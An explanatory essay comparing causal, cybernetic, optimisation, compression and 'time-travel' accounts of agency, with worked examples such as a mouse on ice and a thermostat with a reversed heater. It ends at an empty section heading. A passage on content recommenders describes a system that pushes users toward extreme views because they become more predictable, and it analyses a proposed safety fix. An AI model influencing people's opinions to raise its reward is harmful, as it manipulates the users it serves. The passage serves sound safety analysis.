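# Causal accounts of agency compared with cybernetic, optimising-system, compression-based and time-travel accounts

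## What are these accounts trying to tell apart?

In philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that pursues goals. People are the standard example, and most writers add animals, firms and some machines. Much of the theory of agents does not need a test for identifying them. An economics textbook, for example, names its consumers and firms at the outset and gives each something to maximise. In other settings, it can be unclear which systems are agents. A person may pursue her own goals in one setting and serve as somebody else's tool in another, and a machine-learning system may consist of several parts that pursue a goal together, though none is an agent alone. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from cases like these and aims for a definition that an investigator can apply without knowing in advance who the decision-makers are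 or what goals they have. The motive is partly practical, since an AI system that competently pursues a goal may behave dangerously in situations that its designers did not foresee.

A rock falls into a pipe, happens to fit exactly, and stops the water. A thermostat keeps a room warm by switching a heater on and off. A mouse looks for cheese and finds it. In each case, something brings about an outcome that an observer could call a goal. Most people can immediately rank the three by how agent-like they are, but find it much harder to say what the ranking is based on. It can't be based on success, since all three succeed, or directly on the laws of physics, since the same laws govern all three. Several other answers have defenders. The difference may be that talk of a goal helps an observer predict the thing, that the thing corrects its own errors, that it would have reached the same end from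 a different start, that it would have acted differently if its actions had had different effects, or that it carries some model of what its actions lead to.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Several of the formal proposals go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked how an observer can best predict a system, whatever it is made of. *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers a person playing chess against a computer. She could adopt the physical stance and trace the electrical effects of each input through the machine. She could adopt the design stance, assume that the machine works as its designers intended, and follow the program step by step. Neither is workable in practice against a good program. That leaves the intentional stance, in which she also assumes that the design is optimal and asks which move would be most rational given the aims and rules of chess and the information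 the computer has. People predict animals in the same way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, an observer who knows nothing about mouse brains can still predict that it will go for the cheese, by assuming that it believes each is where it sees it and that it wants to eat and avoid danger.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett spelled out the procedure. The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. As a working rule, the beliefs are the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The desires, in the human case, begin with such things as survival, food and comfort. The observer then predicts that the system will act to further those desires, given those beliefs. She starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption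 downward where the system falls short. Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if this procedure reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and he holds that being such a system is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

A definition this broad seems to include everything, an objection Dennett raised himself using the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, which is what it does. Dennett replies that this description adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

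This reply raises a problem, because what counts as added predictive power seems to depend on who is predicting. Dennett took from Robert Nozick the case of Martians who are such good physicists that they can compute all human behaviour from the motion of particles, without needing to talk of beliefs. He denied that this makes people believers only in the eyes of observers with limited minds. The Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors, he argued, and still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anybody looks for it. He concluded that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. This is firmer than his 1971 position that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies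 of somebody trying to predict it. In 1981 he conceded that his earlier presentation had sometimes invited a more relativist reading.

Dennett supplied a test, but he gave no measure of how well the stance must work and named no single property that makes it work. He required a description in terms of goals to be justified by its predictions, which suggests scoring it against rival descriptions. He also wrote that the patterns in human affairs absorb physical perturbations, which suggests disturbing a system to see whether it still ends up in the same place. And when he imagined giving a simple controller more and more senses and abilities, he remarked that a rich enough system, put in a changed environment, will move into a new internal state that works there. That suggests changing the world and watching whether the behaviour changes to suit it. Prediction, robustness and adaptation often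 go together in people, but they may not in other systems. A theorist who builds on any one of them can fairly claim to be making Dennett's test more precise.

### Five answers

In Kenton and colleagues' causal account, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes) if its actions influenced the world differently. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it.

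The cybernetic account is much older. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow stated in *Behavior, purpose and teleology* (1943) that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls the object's behaviour so as to reduce that gap. The idea came out of wartime engineering. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

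Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defined an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target states from any point in a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with their materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes a few walls during the night, the builders still finish the house. Flint held that goal-directed agents are only some of these systems, so anyone who bases an account of agency on his definition also has to explain what distinguishes agents from the others.

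For the compression-based account, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description derives the behaviour from a goal and an environment. A system counts as an agent to the degree that agent descriptions account for its behaviour better than device descriptions do. The result is a probability that depends on the observer's background assumptions. Kenton and colleagues speak of compression because a description that makes behaviour more probable also allows a shorter record of it.

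The time-travel account comes from Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *Saving Time* (2021) describes agency as a kind of time travel, in which later events help to shape earlier ones. An agent uses a model to work out what each of its possible actions would lead to, and chooses on that basis. In a sense, the consequence causes the action, although the action comes earlier in physical time.

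Kenton and colleagues discuss all of these accounts. They conclude that their procedure is "largely consistent" with the informal characterisations of Dennett, Flint, Garrabrant and Wiener. They also claim that it improves on the formal definition of Orseau and colleagues, because it copes better with systems that have only a few possible actions and with systems whose behaviour is optimal by accident. Their detailed comparisons are less uniform. They find a close match with Garrabrant, but write that their definition may be either an elaboration of Dennett and the cyberneticians or an alternative to them, depending on how one interprets those authors. Their reservation about Flint is that he leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment. They set aside a more demanding list of criteria by Richard Ngo, which includes self-awareness and planning,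 because it describes agency in a much stronger sense than they need. "Consistent" therefore covers several different relations. It is also a weak claim, since two definitions can sound alike and still classify the same objects differently.

### Policies, utilities and causal models

Comparing how the accounts apply to particular objects requires some technical terms. The example of a commuter who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella is enough to introduce them.

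Her policy might be to take the umbrella whenever the forecast puts the chance of rain above 20 per cent. The policy covers every possible forecast, including those she never sees, and it may leave some choices to chance. Kenton and colleagues call the rule for a single decision a decision rule, and the full set of an agent's decision rules its policy. In Orseau and colleagues' formalism, a policy assigns a probability to each action given everything that has happened so far.

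Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Suppose that arriving dry is worth 1 to the commuter, arriving wet is worth 0, and carrying the umbrella reduces her utility by 0.2 whether or not it rains. With the umbrella, her utility is always 0.8. Without it, if the chance of rain is *r*, her expected utility (the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is 1 − *r*. The umbrella is the better choice when *r* is greater than 0.2, so her policy maximises expected utility if the forecasts are accurate. Of the two formal accounts, Kenton and colleagues' treats utility as a variable in a model of the world, and experiments should reveal which variable it is. Orseau and colleagues' starts from a set of candidate utility functions and calculates how well each would explain the behaviour.

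A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. In the commuter's case, arrows run from the overnight weather to both the forecast and the rain. Another runs from the forecast to the umbrella, and both the rain and the umbrella have arrows to whether she gets wet. No arrow joins the forecast to the rain. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a plain-language summary of their work, Kenton and colleagues describe how to find such arrows by changing one variable, holding all the others fixed, and checking whether the variable of interest responds.

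A structural causal model adds equations to the graph. Each variable in the model gets an equation that fixes its value from the variables with arrows into it, together with random influences from outside the model. Write *R* = 1 for rain, *D* = 1 for taking the umbrella and *W* = 1 for getting wet. If the umbrella never fails, then

*W* = *R* × (1 − *D*),

and she gets wet only when it rains and the umbrella is at home. The equation for *D* is her policy. When Kenton and colleagues model a decision problem they leave the equation for each decision blank, and the decision-maker fills it in by choosing a decision rule.

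An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others alone. Suppose that a prankster alters the commuter's weather app so that it always shows a 90 per cent chance of rain. The forecast *F* no longer depends on the weather, and its equation becomes *F* = 0.9, written do(*F* = 0.9) in the standard notation. The commuter now takes her umbrella every day, but it rains no more often than before. Intervening on a variable can therefore support different conclusions from observing it. Seeing a high forecast on a working app gives the commuter good reason to expect rain, but the prankster learns nothing about the weather by setting the number. This is a hard intervention, which fixes a variable's value, whereas a soft intervention replaces the variable's rule with a new one. For example, if someone swaps the umbrella for one full of holes, *W* equals *R* whatever she carries. In the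 causal account, the rule behind each variable, which Kenton and colleagues call its mechanism, is itself a variable on which an experimenter can intervene.

The holes also show how a claim about observed behaviour differs from a counterfactual one. A diary might record what the commuter did every morning last year, which was to take the umbrella when the forecast was above 20 per cent and leave it otherwise. The claim that she would have left it at home had it been full of holes is counterfactual, and if the umbrella was sound all year, we can't tell from the diary whether it is true. Another commuter, who takes his umbrella out of habit whenever the app shows more than 20 per cent, could have kept an identical diary. To tell the two apart, someone has to replace both umbrellas with ones full of holes, let the commuters know, and see whether they still take them when the forecast is above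 20 per cent.

The five accounts differ in how far they rely on claims of this kind. Orseau and colleagues calculate their probability from the behaviour alone. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined their method as the study of an object's output and its relation to the input. That sounds like observation, but saying that an error controls the output already implies that a different error would have produced a different output. Garrabrant's definition concerns what happens inside the system, in particular whether a model of consequences shapes the choice. Flint's account and that of Kenton and colleagues both depend on what would happen under changed conditions, but the changes differ. Flint's disturbances alter the state of things, as when somebody moves the umbrella to another hook. Kenton and colleagues alter what an action leads to, as holes in the umbrella do. The commuter with the fixed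 habit may well adapt to the first change by finding his umbrella, yet fail to adapt to the second and carry it into the rain despite the holes.

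## How does the causal account decide what is an agent?

Swapping the commuters' umbrellas tests whether changing one rule, how well an umbrella keeps off the rain, also changes another, the commuter's policy. An ordinary structural causal model can't show one rule depending on another, because its arrows only join quantities such as the forecast and the rain. Kenton and colleagues therefore also allow arrows between the rules, which they call mechanisms.

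### Rules that depend on other rules

The causal account builds on game theory. A game theorist usually writes down a game and then solves it, and the diagram of the game leaves out how the players arrive at their policies. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that the missing part is causal, because a player's policy depends on the details of the game and often on the other players' policies. They gave each variable in the diagram an additional parent that holds its rule. For a decision, this parent is the decision rule, and for any other variable it is the set of numbers that fix the variable's probabilities. Arrows can run from any of these rules into a decision rule. A "rationality relation" specifies which decision rules a player might adopt in response to those rules. The usual choice is a best response, a rule that maximises the player's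 expected utility given what everybody else does.

Hammond and colleagues' diagrams label the decisions and utilities from the start. Kenton and colleagues want to discover these labels, so they remove them and call the result a mechanised structural causal model. Its object-level variables describe what happens, such as which way a mouse turns. Each object-level variable *V* has its own mechanism variable, written *Ṽ*, which fixes how *V* depends on the other object-level variables. Arrows between mechanism variables may form loops, as when two firms each choose a pricing policy to suit the other's, but arrows between object-level variables may not.

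Causal machine learning commonly assumes that mechanisms do not influence one another, and arrows between mechanisms violate this assumption. In the standard example, altitude affects air temperature through the same physical law in every country, however mountainous the country is. A firm, however, adapts its pricing policy to its customers. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods that assume independent mechanisms may fail on data that agents helped to generate, such as sociological data.

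### Whether the system can learn of the change

When a model includes mechanisms, an experimenter can intervene in two ways. A mechanism intervention changes a rule, and any system able to adapt to the new rule has a chance to do so. An object-level intervention sets a variable's value on one occasion, after all the mechanisms, including policies, are in place.

Kenton and colleagues explain the difference between mechanism and object-level interventions with repeated trials. An experimenter repeatedly puts a mouse into the same small world, and the mouse can change its behaviour between rounds, but only on the basis of earlier rounds. Moving the cheese from mostly on the right to mostly on the left in every round is a mechanism intervention, which the mouse can discover and respond to by changing its policy. Waiting until the mouse has settled into a routine and then, in a single round,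 picking it up and putting it down on the left is an object-level intervention, which the mouse has had no earlier round to learn about. To measure a mechanism such as the mouse's policy, the experimenter has to watch many rounds after its learning has settled, and she would need infinitely many for complete precision.

In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the first intervention is pre-policy and the second post-policy. They stress that the difference lies in what the agents know when they choose their policies, not in the order of moves in the game. In one example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm deciding whether to hire her knows only whether she went to university. A job is worth 5 to her. University costs her 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains by hiring hard workers and loses by hiring lazy ones. If somebody forces her to go to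 university without the firm's knowledge, her expected payoff is between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on how the existing hiring policy treats graduates. If a lottery decides who goes, and the firm knows this before it sets its policy, a degree no longer carries any information about the worker, so the firm's best policy is to hire everybody. Her expected payoff is then 4.25. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the scheme to interventions that only some of the agents can see.

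The scheme requires someone to have sorted the variables into mechanisms and object-level variables. Ryan Carey, a co-author of Hammond and colleagues' paper, objected to this when Kenton and colleagues presented their work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He wrote that applying the test to a physical system requires first knowing which of its parts counts as a policy, and he doubted that this question has an objectively right answer. Tom Everitt, a co-author of both papers, agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but replied that a repeated game supplies one naturally and pointed to an appendix of *Discovering Agents*.

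The appendix describes a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its choice and reward in the first round affect its policy in the second. If a modeller removes the first round's choice and reward from the diagram, a direct arrow remains from the first round's reward rule to the second round's policy. When she then merges the two rounds, this becomes an arrow between mechanisms, which represents ordinary learning over time. This answers Carey well for systems that face the same situation many times, but it helps less with a system that acts only once, or where people disagree about what counts as the same situation.

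### The mouse on the ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so its final position (*X*) matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The mouse's utility (*U*) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. At the object level, *D* affects *X* and *X* affects *U*. The mechanism *D̃* is the mouse's policy, *X̃* is the slipperiness of the floor and *Ũ* is the distribution of the cheese.

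If the mouse chooses to go right, it can find the cheese in two ways. It can arrive on the right with the cheese there, or slide to the left on an occasion when the cheese is on the left. The probability of finding it is therefore

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left finds the cheese with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese and knows the odds goes right.

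If the experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left. Going right then succeeds only 30 per cent of the time and going left 70 per cent, so the best choice changes from right to left. The same happens if she keeps *q* at its original value and changes *p* to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If she makes both changes, they cancel out and the mouse should go right again. In general, the probability of success is higher for going right than for going left by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is positive when *p* and *q* are both above or both below one half.

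If the mouse learns about these changes and adapts to them, the experimenter finds two arrows between mechanisms, from *X̃* to *D̃* and from *Ũ* to *D̃*. She could easily miss them if her changes are too small. If she lowers *p* only from 0.75 to 0.6, going right still succeeds 58 per cent of the time, so even a perfectly rational mouse would not change its behaviour.

### Wanting the cheese or wanting the square

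The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but we would normally say it wants the cheese and cares about the ice only because the ice affects where it ends up. Watching the mouse under one set of conditions can't establish this. Its position is the only link between its choice and the cheese, so behaviour consistent with seeking cheese is also consistent with simply liking the right-hand square. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores behaviour by how well the pursuit of a goal predicts it. It proves more generally that if an intermediate variable accounts for the whole connection between an action and a target, the behaviour scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate variable as for pursuing the target.

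Kenton and colleagues separate the two with what they call a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. For example, the experimenter could start handing out cheese at random, with the same probability wherever the mouse is. Because this is a mechanism intervention, the mouse can learn that its position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese.

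An arrow from one mechanism *W̃* to another mechanism *Ṽ* is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* after the experimenter has stopped everything directly downstream of *W* from depending on it.
2. *Ṽ* no longer responds to *W̃* after she has stopped everything directly downstream of *V* from depending on it.

The first condition checks that *W* matters for its own sake and not for what it leads to. The second checks that the rule for *V* responds because of what *V* brings about. The second is stricter. The first is met if the response survives under at least one such intervention, but a single remaining response under the second disqualifies the arrow.

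The arrow from the cheese's mechanism *Ũ* to the policy *D̃* meets both conditions. It meets the first because nothing in the model is downstream of *U*, so there is nothing to cut and the mouse still responds to the cheese. To test the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, perhaps by putting it in a square chosen by a coin toss. The mouse can then do nothing to get the cheese, so it has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves.

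The arrow from the position's mechanism *X̃* fails the first condition. Once the experimenter hands out cheese at random, the mouse gains nothing by ending up in one square rather than another, so it stops adapting to the ice. A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adapting, choosing right on ordinary ice and left if the ice usually carried it the wrong way.

### From experiments to a diagram of agents

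The first of the two algorithms in Kenton and colleagues' procedure builds the mechanised diagram from experiments. The experimenter runs the usual test for an arrow on every ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms. This means varying the first variable and checking whether the second changes while holding all the others fixed. The mouse's world has six variables, so the experimenter tests 30 ordered pairs.

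One comparison per pair may not be enough. To check whether the mouse's choice affects its position, for instance, the experimenter has to fix the slipperiness of the floor at some value. If she fixes it at *p* = 0.5, the mouse ends up on each side equally often whatever it chooses, and she misses the arrow from *D* to *X*. She therefore has to try other settings before concluding that no arrow exists. Algorithm 1 next checks that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism among its parents, and returns an error if not. Finally, it applies the two conditions to every arrow between mechanisms and marks the terminal edges.

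Algorithm 2 classifies the variables without further experiments. If a terminal edge runs from *W̃* to *Ṽ*, then *V* is a decision and *W* is a utility. Every other variable is a chance variable, whose value simply follows its probabilities. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the mouse's world, the algorithm labels *D* as a decision, *U* as the same agent's utility and *X* as a chance variable. It finds no agents in a system where *X* affects *Y*, *Y* affects *Z* and no mechanism responds to any other.

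All this could take a lot of computation. Answering questions on the Alignment Forum, Kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, though he said he had not considered the matter in detail. The number of pairs of variables does grow that way, but Algorithm 1 may have to go through every combination of values for the remaining variables before it can rule out an arrow, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. According to the paper, more efficient methods of causal discovery exist, but they require further assumptions. Everitt thought it hardly matters whether a practical algorithm is available, since the main value of the work lies in clarifying concepts.

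### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 1 in Kenton and colleagues' paper says that if a system is a mechanised game that satisfies five assumptions, the two algorithms together recover its true diagram, with the right arrows, decisions and utilities and the right division into agents. In plain words, the assumptions are as follows:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Causal paths from decisions to utilities tie all of an agent's decisions and utilities together, and do not tie them to another agent's.
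2. Whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes, every agent plays a best response in every situation it might face.
3. If several decision rules are equally good, the agent picks among them by a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way, and can do so in a manner that lets the agents know.

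The theorem assumes a system that already contains decisions and utilities, and shows that the procedure finds them. It therefore can't settle whether adaptation is the right criterion for agency. In particular, the fourth assumption stipulates that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. Someone who thinks other things also adapt this way will not accept the theorem as evidence that they don't.

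Kenton and colleagues describe all the assumptions except the first as "more benign". This is reasonable for checking a diagram on paper, but the second and fifth are much harder to satisfy in experiments on a real system.

The assumption of perfect best response requires the mouse to choose correctly even when its options are almost equally good. With *q* at 0.9, the mouse's best choice changes as *p* crosses 0.5. At *p* = 0.51, going right finds the cheese 50.8 per cent of the time and going left 49.2 per cent. A mouse would need thousands of attempts in each direction to detect that difference. The assumption also requires it to choose correctly in every other world that the experimenter can devise, including those unlike anything it or its ancestors have encountered.

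The formal background allows a less strict standard. Hammond and colleagues let a rationality relation describe agents who settle for a result within some margin of the best, and even agents who choose at random. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, cites a later theorem by Richens and Everitt on a related question. The theorem requires only bounded regret, which means that under each intervention the agent may fall short of the best possible result by a limited amount.

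Part of the proof of Theorem 1 would also hold under a weaker assumption than perfect rationality. To show that the procedure finds every decision, Kenton and colleagues imagine an experimenter who simplifies the world until the agent's utility is 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and then swaps the two. An agent that fails to notice a difference of one or two percentage points may still pass this test easily. Perfect rationality matters more for the second condition on terminal edges, which requires the agent not to respond when its action has no effect. A mouse might always head for the side where the cheese usually is, even after the experimenter has started placing it by coin toss. Its policy still responds to the cheese when it has no reason to, so the arrow from *Ũ* is no longer labelled terminal. The algorithm then finds no decision and no agent, although the mouse seeks cheese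 competently whenever its actions have an effect.

The fifth assumption is demanding in a different way. For the mouse, the experimenter needs a floor that always carries it to the opposite side and a supply of cheese that appears only where the mouse isn't. Both are easy to arrange in a computer simulation, where Kenton and colleagues say experiments require few resources. For a firm, she might have to make customers buy more whenever the price rises, and make sure the firm knew. Kenton and colleagues also suggest running the procedure as a thought experiment, but then the modeller has to guess how the system would respond, and wrong guesses can make the diagram wrong.

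The procedure can find decisions without the full set of assumptions. According to Kenton and colleagues, it identifies a decision if the model includes the agent's utility, or at least some variable on the way to it, and if that variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. There must also be interventions that change the agent's best policy, in a form the agent can respond to. Kenton and colleagues warn that the procedure may produce false positives under these weaker conditions. For example, a mouse that has found cheese on the right for most of its life may still head there after the experimenter has started handing out cheese at random, and may correct for the ice to get there. The algorithm then treats the arrow from the position's mechanism as terminal and marks the right-hand square as something the mouse values. That is an error in a game where cheese is the mouse's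 only utility, though one could also say that the mouse has acquired a second goal. The procedure can also miss a decision under the weaker conditions. The mouse that follows the cheese even when its choices have no effect can meet all of them and still go undetected, so the conditions seem to assume that an agent ignores what it can't influence.

Kenton and colleagues find the first assumption troublesome because it excludes some familiar cases. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it has to infer from what the human does. Both have the same utility, so terminal edges connect that utility to both their decisions, and Algorithm 2 combines the human and the robot into one agent. Kenton and colleagues think that the mechanised diagram is correct here and that the mistake comes from the rule for grouping decisions, which they hope to improve. The procedure still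 detects agency in the system, but not the number of agents. It can also miss a decision that affects the agent's own payoff only through another agent's response.

### Influence that an ordinary diagram hides

Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to several diagrams of AI systems drawn by other researchers. Their most consequential example is a content-recommendation system, which might push people towards extreme views because people with such views are more predictable and it is easier to find content they will click on. As a remedy, Everitt and other colleagues proposed in 2021 to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. The model would represent the user's opinions before she saw the recommendation.

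In the ordinary diagram of this design, the recommendation affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions do not affect the predicted clicks. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the system has no incentive to control how the user's opinions change, and judged the design safe.

Unlike the ordinary diagram, the mechanised diagram shows where the model of the user came from. Developers commonly train such models on records of what people clicked in the past. Suppose people began to react to inflammatory videos by hardening their views and watching more of them. A model trained on their behaviour would predict more clicks for inflammatory videos, and a system trained to maximise predicted clicks would recommend them more often. The mechanised diagram represents this with two arrows, one from how people react to the rule for predicted clicks, and one from that rule to the recommendation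 policy. The ordinary diagram has no mechanisms, so it has neither arrow. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different way of obtaining the predictions, which would remove the first arrow. The ordinary diagram fits both versions, so nobody can use it to tell the safe design from the unsafe one.

Only the second of the two arrows in this path meets both conditions for a terminal edge. The first arrow fails the second condition because predicted clicks have nothing downstream to cut, so their rule still responds to people's reactions. The algorithm therefore correctly avoids classifying predicted clicks as a decision. The second arrow, from the rule for predicted clicks to the recommendation policy, is terminal because the designers train the system to maximise predicted clicks.

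Kenton and colleagues interpret the path as showing that the system influences people in a goal-directed way, since its policy adapts to how its recommendations change them. This may go too far. Elsewhere in the paper they argue that a system must adapt in this way to count as trying to influence something, but not that adapting is enough. The system would recommend different videos if people reacted differently, but its reward is still based on the user's original opinions, so changing this particular user's mind does not increase it. The example does show that the original argument for safety has a gap. However, it was not tested on an actual recommender, and the system in it adapts when developers retrain it.

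Kenton and colleagues generalise from this case that an analyst can trust conclusions about incentives from an ordinary diagram only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of variables other than decisions. To check this for a recommender, the analyst has to find out whether the behaviour of the people it influences was used to build the model that scores it.

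## Is feedback control enough for agency?

A system can respond to the results of its actions without changing its policy. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of the room it heats and reduces the heating as the room warms up. The founders of cybernetics regarded this kind of correction as the mark of purposeful behaviour. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) described the field as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. On the causal account, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, since it would keep applying the same rule to the temperature it measures even if the heater started to cool the room.

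### Purpose as the correction of errors

*Behavior, purpose and teleology* arrives at feedback by dividing behaviour into smaller and smaller classes. Any change in an object relative to its surroundings counts as behaviour, and the behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the energy the bird uses stays outside it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something else. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted this definition was vague but thought the concept too useful to give up. By their definition, some machines have a purpose of their own, such as a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. Roulette wheels don't, because they are random by design, and neither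 do clocks, because their movement has no particular end point.

The next division depends on whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is happening, as in negative feedback. Positive feedback adds to the original signal without correcting the behaviour. The three authors held that purpose requires negative feedback, yet they also listed purposeful behaviour without it. For example, a snake strikes at a frog so quickly that nothing it sees after starting can alter the strike. One way to reconcile the two statements is to require signals from the goal only at some point, since the snake had to see the frog before it struck. But another of their examples is a machine set to hit a glowing object, although the machine can't detect light. Only the person who aimed it received a signal from the goal, so the claim that purpose requires feedback holds for this machine only if that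 person counts as part of the system.

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, applied similar ideas to survival. His example is a mouse trying to escape from a cat. Only some of the mouse's possible states count as a living mouse, and it survives if the encounter leaves it in one of them. More generally, an organism survives if certain essential variables stay within physiological limits, and regulation is whatever keeps them there. Ashby believed that all of an organism's dealings with the outside world are regulation, including the "higher" ones. If he was right, a person pursuing a career and a thermostat heating a room differ only in complexity. He began by assuming that the regulator already exists, and left the question of what made it for a later chapter.

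### A thermostat with the heater reversed

A small model shows what a thermostat can and can't correct. Let *T* be the temperature of a room and *d* the temperature outside, both in degrees Celsius. Without heating, the room drifts towards the outside temperature, and the drift in degrees per hour equals the gap between them. A heater with output *u* adds *b* × *u*, where *b* is the effect of one unit of output. The temperature therefore changes at the rate

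−(*T* − *d*) + *b* × *u*.

The thermostat is set to 20 degrees and follows the rule *u* = 9(20 − *T*), so it calls for nine units of heat for every degree the room is below 20. Above 20 degrees, the output is negative and the unit cools the room. With a normal heater, *b* = 1, and the room's temperature changes at a rate of 180 + *d* − 10*T*. This rate is zero when *T* = 18 + 0.1*d*, so the room settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside and at 19 when it is 10 degrees outside. The same change outside would warm an unheated room by the full 10 degrees.

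The room stays below 20 because this thermostat only calls for heat while there is an error. Holding the room at 18 degrees in freezing weather takes 18 units of heat, which requires an error of 2 degrees. If the thermostat called for 99 units per degree, the room would settle at 19.8. *Ashby Ch 12*, a modern rewrite of Ashby's chapter on error-controlled regulators, contrasts them with regulators that measure the disturbance directly, and concludes that control by error can never be perfect. But measuring the disturbance has a worse drawback, which Kennaway (2015) points out in *When causation does not imply correlation*: such a controller would leave every disturbance it did not sense unopposed, and would need an accurate model of its surroundings to counter the ones it did sense. The thermostat needs no information about the weather, and it also corrects for an open window or a crowd of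 guests.

Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that it cools when it should heat, which makes *b* = −1. The rate becomes 8*T* − 180 + *d*. In freezing weather, a room at 18 degrees starts to lose 36 degrees per hour. As it gets colder, the error grows, the thermostat increases the heater's output, and the room cools faster. In the model, the temperature falls without limit and passes zero after about 12 minutes. The thermostat hasn't changed, but the feedback has gone from negative to positive, so negative feedback is a property of the thermostat and the heater together. Reversing one sign in the rule, to *u* = −9(20 − *T*), would bring the room back to 18 degrees, but the thermostat cannot make that change.

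A weaker heater gives a less clear result. If *b* falls from 1 to 0.5 in freezing weather, the room settles at about 16.4 degrees and the thermostat's output rises from 18 units to about 33. In the causal account the policy is the rule, *u* = 9(20 − *T*), which hasn't changed, although the higher output looks like adaptation to a change in what the thermostat's actions do. A modeller who ignored the rule and treated the average output as the policy would find that it responds to the heater's strength. But the thermostat would still fail the second condition for a terminal edge, which requires a policy to stop responding once its actions have no effect. With the heater disconnected, its output still rises when the room gets colder.

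### Four verdicts on the thermostat

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the existing thermostat is not an agent, because it will not adapt to the reversed heater. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the reversal. A commenter on *Without models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly said that control systems blindly follow rules produced by somebody else's rationality.

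The cyberneticians would almost certainly have called the thermostat's behaviour purposeful. *Behavior, purpose and teleology* does not mention thermostats, but a heating system, like the torpedo, has its own source of energy and corrects its own errors. Requiring an energy source rules out some simpler objects. Kennaway does not count a nail as a control system, even though it may hold an object in place against various forces, because it does nothing active to keep the object there. The same reasoning excludes the rock in the pipe.

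Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between devices and agents, and report that Dennett also treats it as a borderline case, the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. It can be described as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that tries to keep the temperature close to the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. An observer who also saw the thermostat connected to the reversed heater could choose between them. The device description would still fit exactly, but an agent that wanted the room near 20 degrees would do the opposite of what the thermostat does, unless it falsely believed that the heater was normal. An agent able to learn would soon give up that belief as the room got colder.

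These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were classifying behaviour, and "purposeful" was a broad class with further divisions. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone. A cybernetician could therefore agree that a thermostat is a very poor example of an agent, but would probably say that it lacks prediction, whereas Kenton and colleagues say that it cannot change its rule. A system can have either ability without the other. For example, a missile that predicts its target's path but has a fixed steering rule will crash if somebody reverses its fins.

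### Feedback that changes its own rule

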